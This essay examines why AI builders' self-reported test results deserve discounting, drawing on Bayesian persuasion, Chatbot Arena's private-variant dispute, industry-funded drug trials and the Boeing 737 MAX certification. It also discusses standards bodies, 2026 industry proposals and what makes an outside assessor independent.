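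Publishing the method would correct the mistaken belief, but it would not make the test better. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow analysed this problem in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) summarises. A sender designs the information that a receiver will get, and the receiver updates correctly on it and then acts. If half of all systems are safe, and customers buy a system only when they are at least 60% confident that it is safe, a perfect test would lead them to buy 50 systems out of every 100. If the builder instead designs a test that all the safe systems and two-thirds of the unsafe ones pass, customers will be exactly 60% confident that a system that passes is safe. They will buy 83 systems out of 100, of which 33 are unsafe. The customers know how the test works and reason correctly, but they still buy unsafe systems because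 they have no test that separates them from safe ones.

### Reporting the best run

Selection can also favour the builder when the test is sound. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 400 tasks. Its score will average 50% but vary by chance from run to run. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400, or 2.5 percentage points.

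A company that makes ten such runs and reports the best one will, on average, report a score about 1.54 standard errors, or 3.8 points, too high. Reporting the best of two runs adds about 1.4 points, and reporting the best of 50 adds about 5.6. The same arithmetic applies if the company tests ten equally good versions of a model and releases the one that scored highest.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model has an even chance of solving each task. But a model will solve some tasks every time and others never, so repeated runs on the same tasks vary less and the best run exceeds the average by less. A company can easily remove the bias by averaging the ten runs, which also cuts the standard error to about 0.8 points. If it prefers to report its best run, it can say how many runs it made.

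Errors of this kind are large enough to matter in published work. *Ask Which, Not How Good* collected 60 reported improvements that it could convert to a common 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, smaller than every estimate of measurement error the paper had calculated for such benchmarks. A team that picked its best run could easily report a gain of that size from luck alone.

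### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selection in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that its chance of beating an opponent is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Although the AI companies do not write the questions, cast the votes or set the scoring rule, some could test several versions of a model privately, see the scores and then choose which to release.

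*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. For January to March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories. A later abstract of the paper adds that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place.

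Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure the benefit of several attempts. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulation of the practice is less convincing because they report in their summary that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text that testing 20 adds about 50.

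LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the answer. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. It also noted that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

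The operators are right that chance could produce a 17-point gap when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But a company that picks its best score is taking advantage of that chance, so the overlap between the scores' uncertainty ranges does not show that picking is harmless. The dispute is about how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. The operators' estimate of both is better founded because their simulation started from real votes, as *Feedback on Figure 7* explains.

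*Feedback on Figure 7* also separates luck from real differences between variants. If people really do prefer one version's answers, private testing helps the company find that version, and users benefit. This defence depends on the company releasing the version it tested. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying later that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

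In their first reply to the study, the operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison was disappointed that they did not address the study's point. The rule prevents a company from advertising a score for a model nobody can use, but the company can still see all its private scores before deciding what to release.

The operators have since changed some rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), updated that September, marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires companies that offer a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they intend to release. These changes deal with lucky scores and substituted models. Singh and colleagues had also asked for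 a limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score. The most recent rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a company test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. Leaderboard readers do not learn how many versions a company tried.

Companies that took part also gained data, because the site passed visitors' requests to the models being tested. To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on it and compared its answers with those of a Meta model on a related set of 500 prompts. The model's win rate was 23.5% when one stage of its training included no Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of that stage. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had marked the answers, so the result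 did not show a gain on the live leaderboard. The result does show how a builder with access to questions like those in a test can raise a model's score without improving the model more generally.

Evidence from the wider field is more favourable to builders. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models appear more capable on benchmarks that leading AI companies publicise than on other benchmarks, as they should if companies were tuning models to the publicised tests or reporting only flattering ones. It found no statistically significant evidence that they do. The study could have missed a modest effect, but it counts against the view that companies have widely and greatly inflated their scores.

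### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine has much more evidence on the question because most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare the trials that manufacturers paid for with the rest. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made this comparison. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

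Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, although Cochrane rated the evidence for that as low quality. There was too little data to tell whether sponsored trials differed in their findings on harmful side effects.

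Poor technique does not seem to explain why sponsored trials were more favourable. The review found no difference between sponsored and other trials in how they assigned patients to treatments or in selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored trials more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Checking these trials against a standard list of faults would not have revealed what made them more favourable.

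One possible cause is the choice of what to compare a drug with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Doctors can't use such trials, however well run, to choose between competing companies' drugs. AI builders make a similar choice when they decide which rival models to include in a chart and how to run them.

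Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. Comparing different trials cannot fully rule this out, although Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship does lead to more favourable results. The evidence is mixed in surgery, where *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found an association with sponsorship and six did not. An average ratio of 1.27 justifies some caution about sponsored results, but it does not justify discarding them.

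### Reputation and customers' own tests

The best objection to the second premise is that builders may gain more from accurate claims than from flattering ones. A company that exaggerates can lose customers or face a lawsuit, and a large company has a lot to lose. Meta's experience with Maverick offers some support for this objection. People noticed the customised version within days, and the operators publicly criticised Meta.

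The threat works only if someone is likely to notice. If exposure would cost a company five times what it gains from an exaggeration, it still profits on average from exaggerating when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Maverick was a public product that thousands of people could compare with other models, but few outsiders can check whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon. A company is also more likely to lose its reputation or be held liable for a false statement than for a convenient choice of measure, and one that reports a 100% score by its benchmark's published rule has said nothing false.

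Customers can also test a model themselves, which weakens the third premise. They do not need to see the builder's choices if they can measure what they care about. A law firm that tries a model on 200 of its own old contracts will learn more about how well the model reads contracts than it could from any general benchmark. The first users of Maverick were confused because they did not find it as good as its rank suggested, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report. The objection largely succeeds for everyday performance.

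Relying parties' own tests are a much weaker safeguard against rare or severe harms. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A customer who tries 500 conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing it happen, while a product with a million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases daily. Some relying parties cannot test the system at all. People who live near a laboratory that uses an AI system, for example, bear part of the risk but are not its customers. Relying parties' own tests therefore protect them least when the claim concerns safety, where a mistake can also do the most damage.

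### Outside assessors have interests too

Replacing the builder with someone else does not remove self-interest. Most of the lead researchers on *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard the paper criticises. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the study. The leaderboard's operators also have commercial interests. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains two scoring changes to "the community and our customers".

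One of those changes, on 30 September 2026, was to a score for how well models respond to correction. The old rule gave credit for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made few mistakes had little chance to earn it. The new rule also rewards getting things right the first time. Arena said that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and that the old score did not reflect this advantage. The change is sensible and Arena explained it publicly, but it altered the scores of models that had not themselves changed. An outsider who owns a standard has the same power over results as a builder would.

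Financial interests can also affect people who only review other people's research. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, could not determine whether reviewers' financial conflicts were associated with the results of their reviews. They still advised doctors and patients to rely mainly on reviews without such conflicts, and to read the conclusions of other reviews with scepticism. Assessors who depend on fees from the companies they assess raise a similar concern.

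This objection shows that relying parties should apply the argument to everyone with a stake in the result, but it does not make the builder's claim more reliable. They should discount a competitor's report that a model did badly, just as they discount the builder's report that it did well. A finding is more credible when people with conflicting interests agree on it. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena disputed many of their claims but not their count of 27 variants from Meta. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Because the critics and the operators agree that private testing was common, readers can be more confident of that than of either side's estimate of how much it helped.

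### Unfavourable results

Builders sometimes publish results that count against them. OpenAI found faults in a benchmark it had created, and it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra met two of the company's own danger thresholds. This suggests that builders do not always shape their tests to flatter themselves.

The earlier example shows why relying parties can accept this evidence and still discount favourable results. Of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, the strict test fails 10 safe and 90 unsafe ones, so a system that fails has a 10% chance of being safe. The lenient test fails 5 safe and 40 unsafe ones, so the chance is about 11%. A pass on the lenient test is much weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the strict one, but a fail means almost the same on both. An unfavourable result from a builder is therefore more credible than a favourable one, because it occurred despite any choices the builder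 made that favoured a pass.

Industry-funded research on drinks shows how one-sided published results can be. In *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, Katan (2007) describes an analysis of studies on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, 35 of which tested an intervention. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with 7 of the other 19. These numbers are small, but if sponsored studies almost never report results unfavourable to the sponsor, a reader learns little from another favourable result and much more from the first unfavourable one.

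It can be hard to tell which results are unfavourable to the builder. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking may delay its release, but it also advertises the model's power to investors and to customers who want help with security. Such a finding is more credible when it harms the builder, for example through lost sales or months of work on safeguards. An admission that a model makes things up, or that an earlier score was too high, is easier to interpret because it has no obvious value as advertising.

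Publishing unfavourable results can make a builder's favourable ones more believable, provided outsiders know which tests it ran. If a company names ten tests in advance and later reports nine results, readers can guess that the tenth went badly. Without such a list, they cannot tell whether the failures it publishes are all of them or only those it was willing to admit.

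## Standards written by builders together or under supervision

The people who know most about a new AI model usually work for the company that built it. Builders therefore have a case for helping to write the standard it is tested against, even though outsiders should discount the good results that builders report about themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes this case in detail. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the paper is the builders' own account.

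### What builders know

The Forum believes outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they developed them. Few outside organisations can assess systems both rigorously and securely, and their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. Repeating a company's test properly may require a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the company may be unable to share in full without exposing trade secrets.

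Some of the evidence supports involving builders in writing standards. OpenAI's engineers noticed that the harness for ARC-AGI-3 was discarding their model's reasoning after every move. An outsider who did not know how OpenAI trains its models could easily have attributed the low score to a lack of ability. A Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, concludes that governments should encourage those who know most to set the standards, though it adds that no single entity can do this alone.

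A safety test requires more than knowledge of the model, however. To judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, an assessor also has to know how people make weapons. The Forum acknowledges that outside assessors may be particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where AI companies may lack data or expertise. This weakens the argument from confidential material. Some test questions are too dangerous to publish, but a government laboratory can keep them secret as well as a company can, and it may hold secrets that the company is not allowed to see.

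The Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. In confirmation, the assessor checks the company's own tests, for example by asking whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses its own methods. In supplementation, outside experts help the company build tests for internal use.

Of these, only a robustness assessment removes the procedure, the test items and the scoring rule from the builder's control. The company still sets the pass mark in every case, because it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The Forum recommends repeating a test when a company reports that its model fell just below a danger threshold, which is sensible because a small choice by the builder could have decided the result.

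### Rivals who own a standard together

Computer companies faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when each advertised database speeds from tests it had adapted to suit its own products. In 1988 a group of them founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to write common tests, and workstation makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), mainly to compare processors. MLPerf, which began in 2018, compares AI hardware by measuring how long a computer takes to train a model to a set accuracy, or how fast it runs a trained one. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, now maintains MLPerf.

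In all of these organisations, competitors write the rules together, and the rules limit how far a company can tune its system to the test. SPEC's processor tests have a "base" score, which requires largely uniform settings across the test programs, and an optional "peak" score, which allows different settings for each program. MLPerf has a closed division, where everyone runs an equivalent model, and an open division, where companies can change the model. ARC Prize similarly published two labelled scores for Astra.

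Anyone who publishes a TPC result must also publish a full disclosure report listing the hardware, software, settings and price in enough detail for a competitor to rebuild the system. For the main database tests, a TPC-certified auditor checks the result before publication, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge it. At SPEC and MLPerf, members review one another's results before publication.

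Competitors have good reason to read these documents closely, because a rival's inflated score can cost them sales. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi et al., 2020) reports that in the first round of MLPerf's test of trained models, reviewers found about 40 problems among roughly 180 results in the closed division. The organisers released 166 of those results.

Reviewers also miss problems. In 2024 SPEC disowned more than 2,600 published results for systems with Intel processors, all of which had passed review. It did so because it found that Intel's compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, included an optimization based on prior knowledge of one SPEC test that would speed up few other programs.

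Rules can have gaps. In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database solely to raise its score on a benchmark from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. The TPC later banned such features, which it calls benchmark specials.

This system works well against favouritism toward one company. If Oracle proposes a rule that suits only Oracle, its competitors will vote against it. But they have no such reason to oppose a rule that benefits every member and harms outsiders.

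Suppose five AI companies vote on a stricter safety threshold. It would cost each of them $100 million in delays, or $500 million in total, and prevent $2 billion in expected harm, mostly to other people. If each company expects to bear only $10 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, all five will vote against the threshold, even if they compete fiercely on everything else.

Database companies have shown that rivals can share such an interest. Oracle and Microsoft, both members of the TPC, compete with each other, yet each has sold database software under licences that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission.

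MLCommons has since moved into safety, where a lenient standard matters more. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, grades a chatbot by how often it gives unacceptable answers to hazardous requests. Most of the grades compare the chatbot with a reference made from existing models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models. A customer can't tell from these grades whether any of the models is safe enough. MLCommons limits this problem by reserving its top grade for systems that give unacceptable answers less than 0.1% of the time, regardless of how their competitors perform.

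Rivalry can sometimes make a standard stricter, because a company that already meets a strict threshold may support it to burden competitors that do not. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, sees something like this in AI companies' calls for caution, and said the companies were creating "a wall or a moat", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). A threshold chosen for that reason could be higher than the public needs in some areas and too low in others, because the members would set it to suit their own products.

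Peer review by competitors would also be harder for AI safety than for processors. Anyone can buy the server and the database in a TPC report. An AI company will not give its rivals an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off, and it should not send them a list of requests that get the model to help with weapons. A neutral laboratory would have to check that part.

### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

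The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety requirements for airliners but delegates many of the compliance checks to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, the company pays and manages these employees, but they act for the FAA when they approve part of a design. The arrangement uses the knowledge of engineers who work on the aircraft and saves public money. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

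Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on one such sensor at a time.

Boeing first designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and limited it to moving the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, during development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect these changes. Different parts of the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, so FAA staff could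 not properly assess the whole system.

The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

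Until 2009 the FAA appointed the Boeing employees who represented it, and they reported to the agency. Under the newer system Boeing selected them, and they reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Supervision was also thin. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

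A committee of experts advising the transportation secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it. The House committee also criticised FAA managers for siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. Ending delegation would not have solved that problem, since the managers were already government employees.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers still propose employees to represent the FAA, but the agency must approve them and assign its own specialists to advise them. These representatives can speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings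 on critical design features, it must also check the assumptions about how people will behave.

The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It returned some of that work in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

The FAA owned the standard throughout the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, but this gave limited protection because Boeing ran the tests and could influence which findings reached the agency. Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that there are no universal standards for testing the safety and security of AI systems, so an AI regulator that copied the FAA's arrangement would also need requirements of its own before it could delegate checking them.

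### What AI companies proposed in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made several proposals that differ in who would hold the standard. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic called in June for binding audits of the most advanced models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted an FAA-like federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* contrasts this with a July proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

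Hassabis proposed a standards body funded by AI companies and backed by the US government. Most of its board would be independent technical experts, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its builder could offer it in the US market.

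In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. As a second step, Amodei asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Because laws take time, he wrote, companies should "voluntarily work together to set standards" in parallel with legislation (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

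Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before that essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work was under way, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed more details from a report by The Information, which Stan's outlet had not verified. The new body would write the rules on pre-release tests and incident reports and decide how outside auditors earn certification. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

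Both this plan and Hassabis's are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and is funded by them. But FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. A body without such oversight would lack FINRA's main safeguard against its members' shared interests. Hassabis's plan would keep government backing and add a mostly independent board.

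Critics described the companies' plans more harshly. The Los Angeles Times paraphrased Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as saying that the companies were vowing to create their own auditing parameters and choose who would grade them. Stosz now works for Transluce, which tests AI systems, so he has a professional interest in the outcome. His description fits a plan in which builders certify their auditors, but Amodei had asked for common standards alongside legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while leading the AI race.

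Amodei did not present voluntary standards as sufficient. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements, including risk assessments, testing and auditing. The essay states that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the companies' risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough.

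The White House took a voluntary route. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on internal oversight in September. After a meeting in December, the White House said they had committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to hiring an external auditor by the end of December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, is the source for this account and quotes the White House statement. A company that hires an auditor gives up some control over how the assessment is run, but it may still write the criteria that the auditor applies.

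| Proposal | Who would set the standard | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A federal agency | Could block unsafe models by law |
| Hassabis, July | A body with a mostly independent board, funded by AI companies | Backing at first, then a required pass for the US market |
| Amodei, September | AI companies in democratic countries, together | Legislation in parallel, and support where coordination is legally difficult |
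| Standards Authority, September | A body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No oversight |

Companies that agree on standards may also run into competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies worry about antitrust scrutiny if they work together, and that Anthropic has asked regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination are allowed. Both the companies' worry and regulators' concern about coordination are reasonable. Companies that agree to delay dangerous models may protect the public, but they could use the same meeting to agree on rules that keep out a competitor.

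### A standing board outside the industry

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards and audits led by industry lack credibility and undermine other efforts. It warns that internal audits easily become safety-washing, a show of safety that does little to reduce risk. It instead proposes a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to maintain the rules for how auditors examine AI systems. The paper notes that nuclear power, aviation, accounting and medicines all have independent bodies that keep standards from simply reflecting industry practice.

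The board would have auditors examine how a company develops a model as well as the finished model. If someone corrupts the training data, for example, tests of the finished model may not detect it. Manheim and colleagues also want companies to predict a model's abilities before training it, so that auditors can compare the prediction with the result. They argue that confidentiality need not rule out such audits, since AI auditors could see a company's internal records without making them public, as financial auditors do.

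Both sides cite the speed of AI development. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and make images. They conclude that any fixed standard soon goes out of date, and that a permanent board could keep revising it. A builder can reply that a board would learn about each change later than the company that made it. International standards often take about three years to write, while models took eight months to go from failing most of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to solving most of them. The board would also need people who understand the newest models, and many of those people work for the builders or hope to.

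This reply is strong for technical procedure. A board that had to design a new test harness for every model would fall behind, so it would do better to approve or reject procedures that builders propose. The reply is much weaker for the pass mark. How much help with a biological weapon is too much depends on the possible harm and on what the public will accept. Builders have no special authority on either, and the decision doesn't require knowing how OpenAI trains its models.

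A board outside the industry can also be independent of the government of the day. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Either kind of independence can fail. Manheim and colleagues cite aviation as a model and warn that companies can capture the bodies that regulate them. The FAA was formally separate from Boeing but came to depend on the company for much of its information.

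### When a builder's standard deserves belief

A builder can write a standard that outsiders have good reason to trust if the builder gives up certain kinds of control. The procedure, scoring rule and pass mark should be fixed before the builder sees the results. Someone who would gain from finding a mistake, or at least lose nothing by reporting one, should be able to examine the method and repeat the important tests. Where other people bear the risk, they or someone who answers to them should set the pass mark. When the builder revises the standard, it should explain the change and show what results the old version would have given.

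MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware, comes close to meeting these conditions, and it needs no public pass mark because buyers can decide how much speed they want. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 meets fewer of them, because the company both set the level and judged the evidence.

Reporting should be the first of the eight powers that the builder gives up. An assessor needs to see unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, and to publish its conclusions without the builder's permission. At Boeing, a test had revealed the danger years before the crashes, but the result did not reach the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI kept a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR gave no sign that OpenAI had used it. Giving up that right would do a builder little harm, since the two sides can agree in advance on which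 technical secrets the assessor must leave out.

Builders should next give up setting the pass mark, at least for dangers to people outside the company. This will take longer, because someone with public authority has to be ready to set it. Builders can keep drafting the procedures, where their knowledge is most useful, provided an assessor is free to say publicly that a procedure is bad.

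## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor can depend on a builder in several ways at once, so it helps to ask about each separately. Even if OpenAI gave up its legal right to block METR's conclusions, METR would still need OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model, and OpenAI would still decide how long the test could last.

| Kind of independence | Test question |
|---|---|
| Ownership and governance | Does the builder own part of the assessor, sit on its board or choose its managers? |
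| Money | Would the assessor lose income if it reported a bad result? |
| Personnel | Do the people doing the work have past, present or future jobs at the builder, shares in it, or close friends and relatives there? |
| Access and infrastructure | Can the builder withdraw the model, data or computing power that the assessor needs? |
| Choice of method | Who decides what to test and how? |
| Publication | Can the assessor publish an unwelcome finding without the builder's permission? |
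| Shared outlook | Would the assessor think of a question that the builder's own staff had missed? |

Shared outlook is the hardest of these to check, because an assessor can share a builder's assumptions without any contract or payment between them. Suppose three assessors each have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overlook it only 0.8% of the time. But if they learned the same methods from the same people, they may miss the same things, and the chance that all three overlook the flaw could be close to 20%. The second and third reports would then add almost nothing to the first.

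Shared backgrounds are hard to avoid in a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and a few government agencies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers. A rule against all past ties would exclude many of the people qualified to do the work.

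### Independence, impartiality and competence

Independence describes an assessor's situation, while impartiality describes its judgement. A laboratory with no ties to a company may still be biased against it, and OpenAI's own staff criticised a benchmark OpenAI had created. Outsiders can rarely observe bias directly, but they can find out who owns and pays an assessor, so they use independence as a rough guide to impartiality.

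An assessor must also be competent, a requirement that the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* lists alongside independence. In tests for dangerous abilities, an unskilled assessor is likely to err in the builder's favour, because a poor test harness produces a low score, which makes the system look safer than it is. An assessor with no ties to the industry but little experience of AI could give a builder a more favourable result than a skilled assessor with some ties.

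Financial auditors distinguish independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor is independent of mind if no outside pressure affects its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would see no tie serious enough to compromise its judgement. METR's policy on conflicts of interest uses a similar test of appearance. Staff list the conflicts of everyone working on an assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person unconnected with METR would trust the result materially less after reading the list.

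The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes that test against METR and its peers in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), arguing that independence is ultimately a matter of how a reasonable observer sees the assessor. That goes too far as a definition, because a secret payment compromises an assessor even if nobody finds out. But people who rely on an assessment have to go by what they can see. This gives assessors an incentive to hide their ties, since one that discloses nothing can look more independent than one that lists every friendship. A reasonable observer should therefore count missing disclosures against an assessor.

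### Three types of inspection body

ISO and IEC set rules for inspectors in another of their standards, ISO/IEC 17020. The 2012 edition requires every inspection body to be impartial but recognises three degrees of independence:

- A Type A body is independent of everyone involved. Neither it nor its staff may design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. It may not have a link to a company that does these things, through common owners, shared board members or contracts, if that link could influence the result.
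- A Type B body is a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that makes or uses the items, and it inspects only for that organisation.
- A Type C body also belongs to such an organisation but does not have to be a separate part of it, and it may inspect for outsiders too. The same person may not both make and inspect an item.

A safety team inside Anthropic that only tests Anthropic's models, and does not build them, resembles a Type B body. Its work can be careful and honest, but it could not use the Type A label under ISO/IEC rules. AI companies could easily adopt similar labels. A reader of a system card would then know whether "the red team" means colleagues of the people who built the model or an outside organisation.

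The three types deal mostly with ownership, personnel and commercial links, and less with access and publication. A lift inspector can usually see the whole lift, and the report normally goes to the client, who can keep it confidential. An AI assessor may see only the parts of a system that the builder chooses to show, and its report is of little use to the public if the builder keeps it confidential.

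### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, covers these points in its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Conrad Stosz, the former US official who criticised AI companies for planning to choose their own graders, chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites version 1 of the standard, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, as updated on 4 December 2025.

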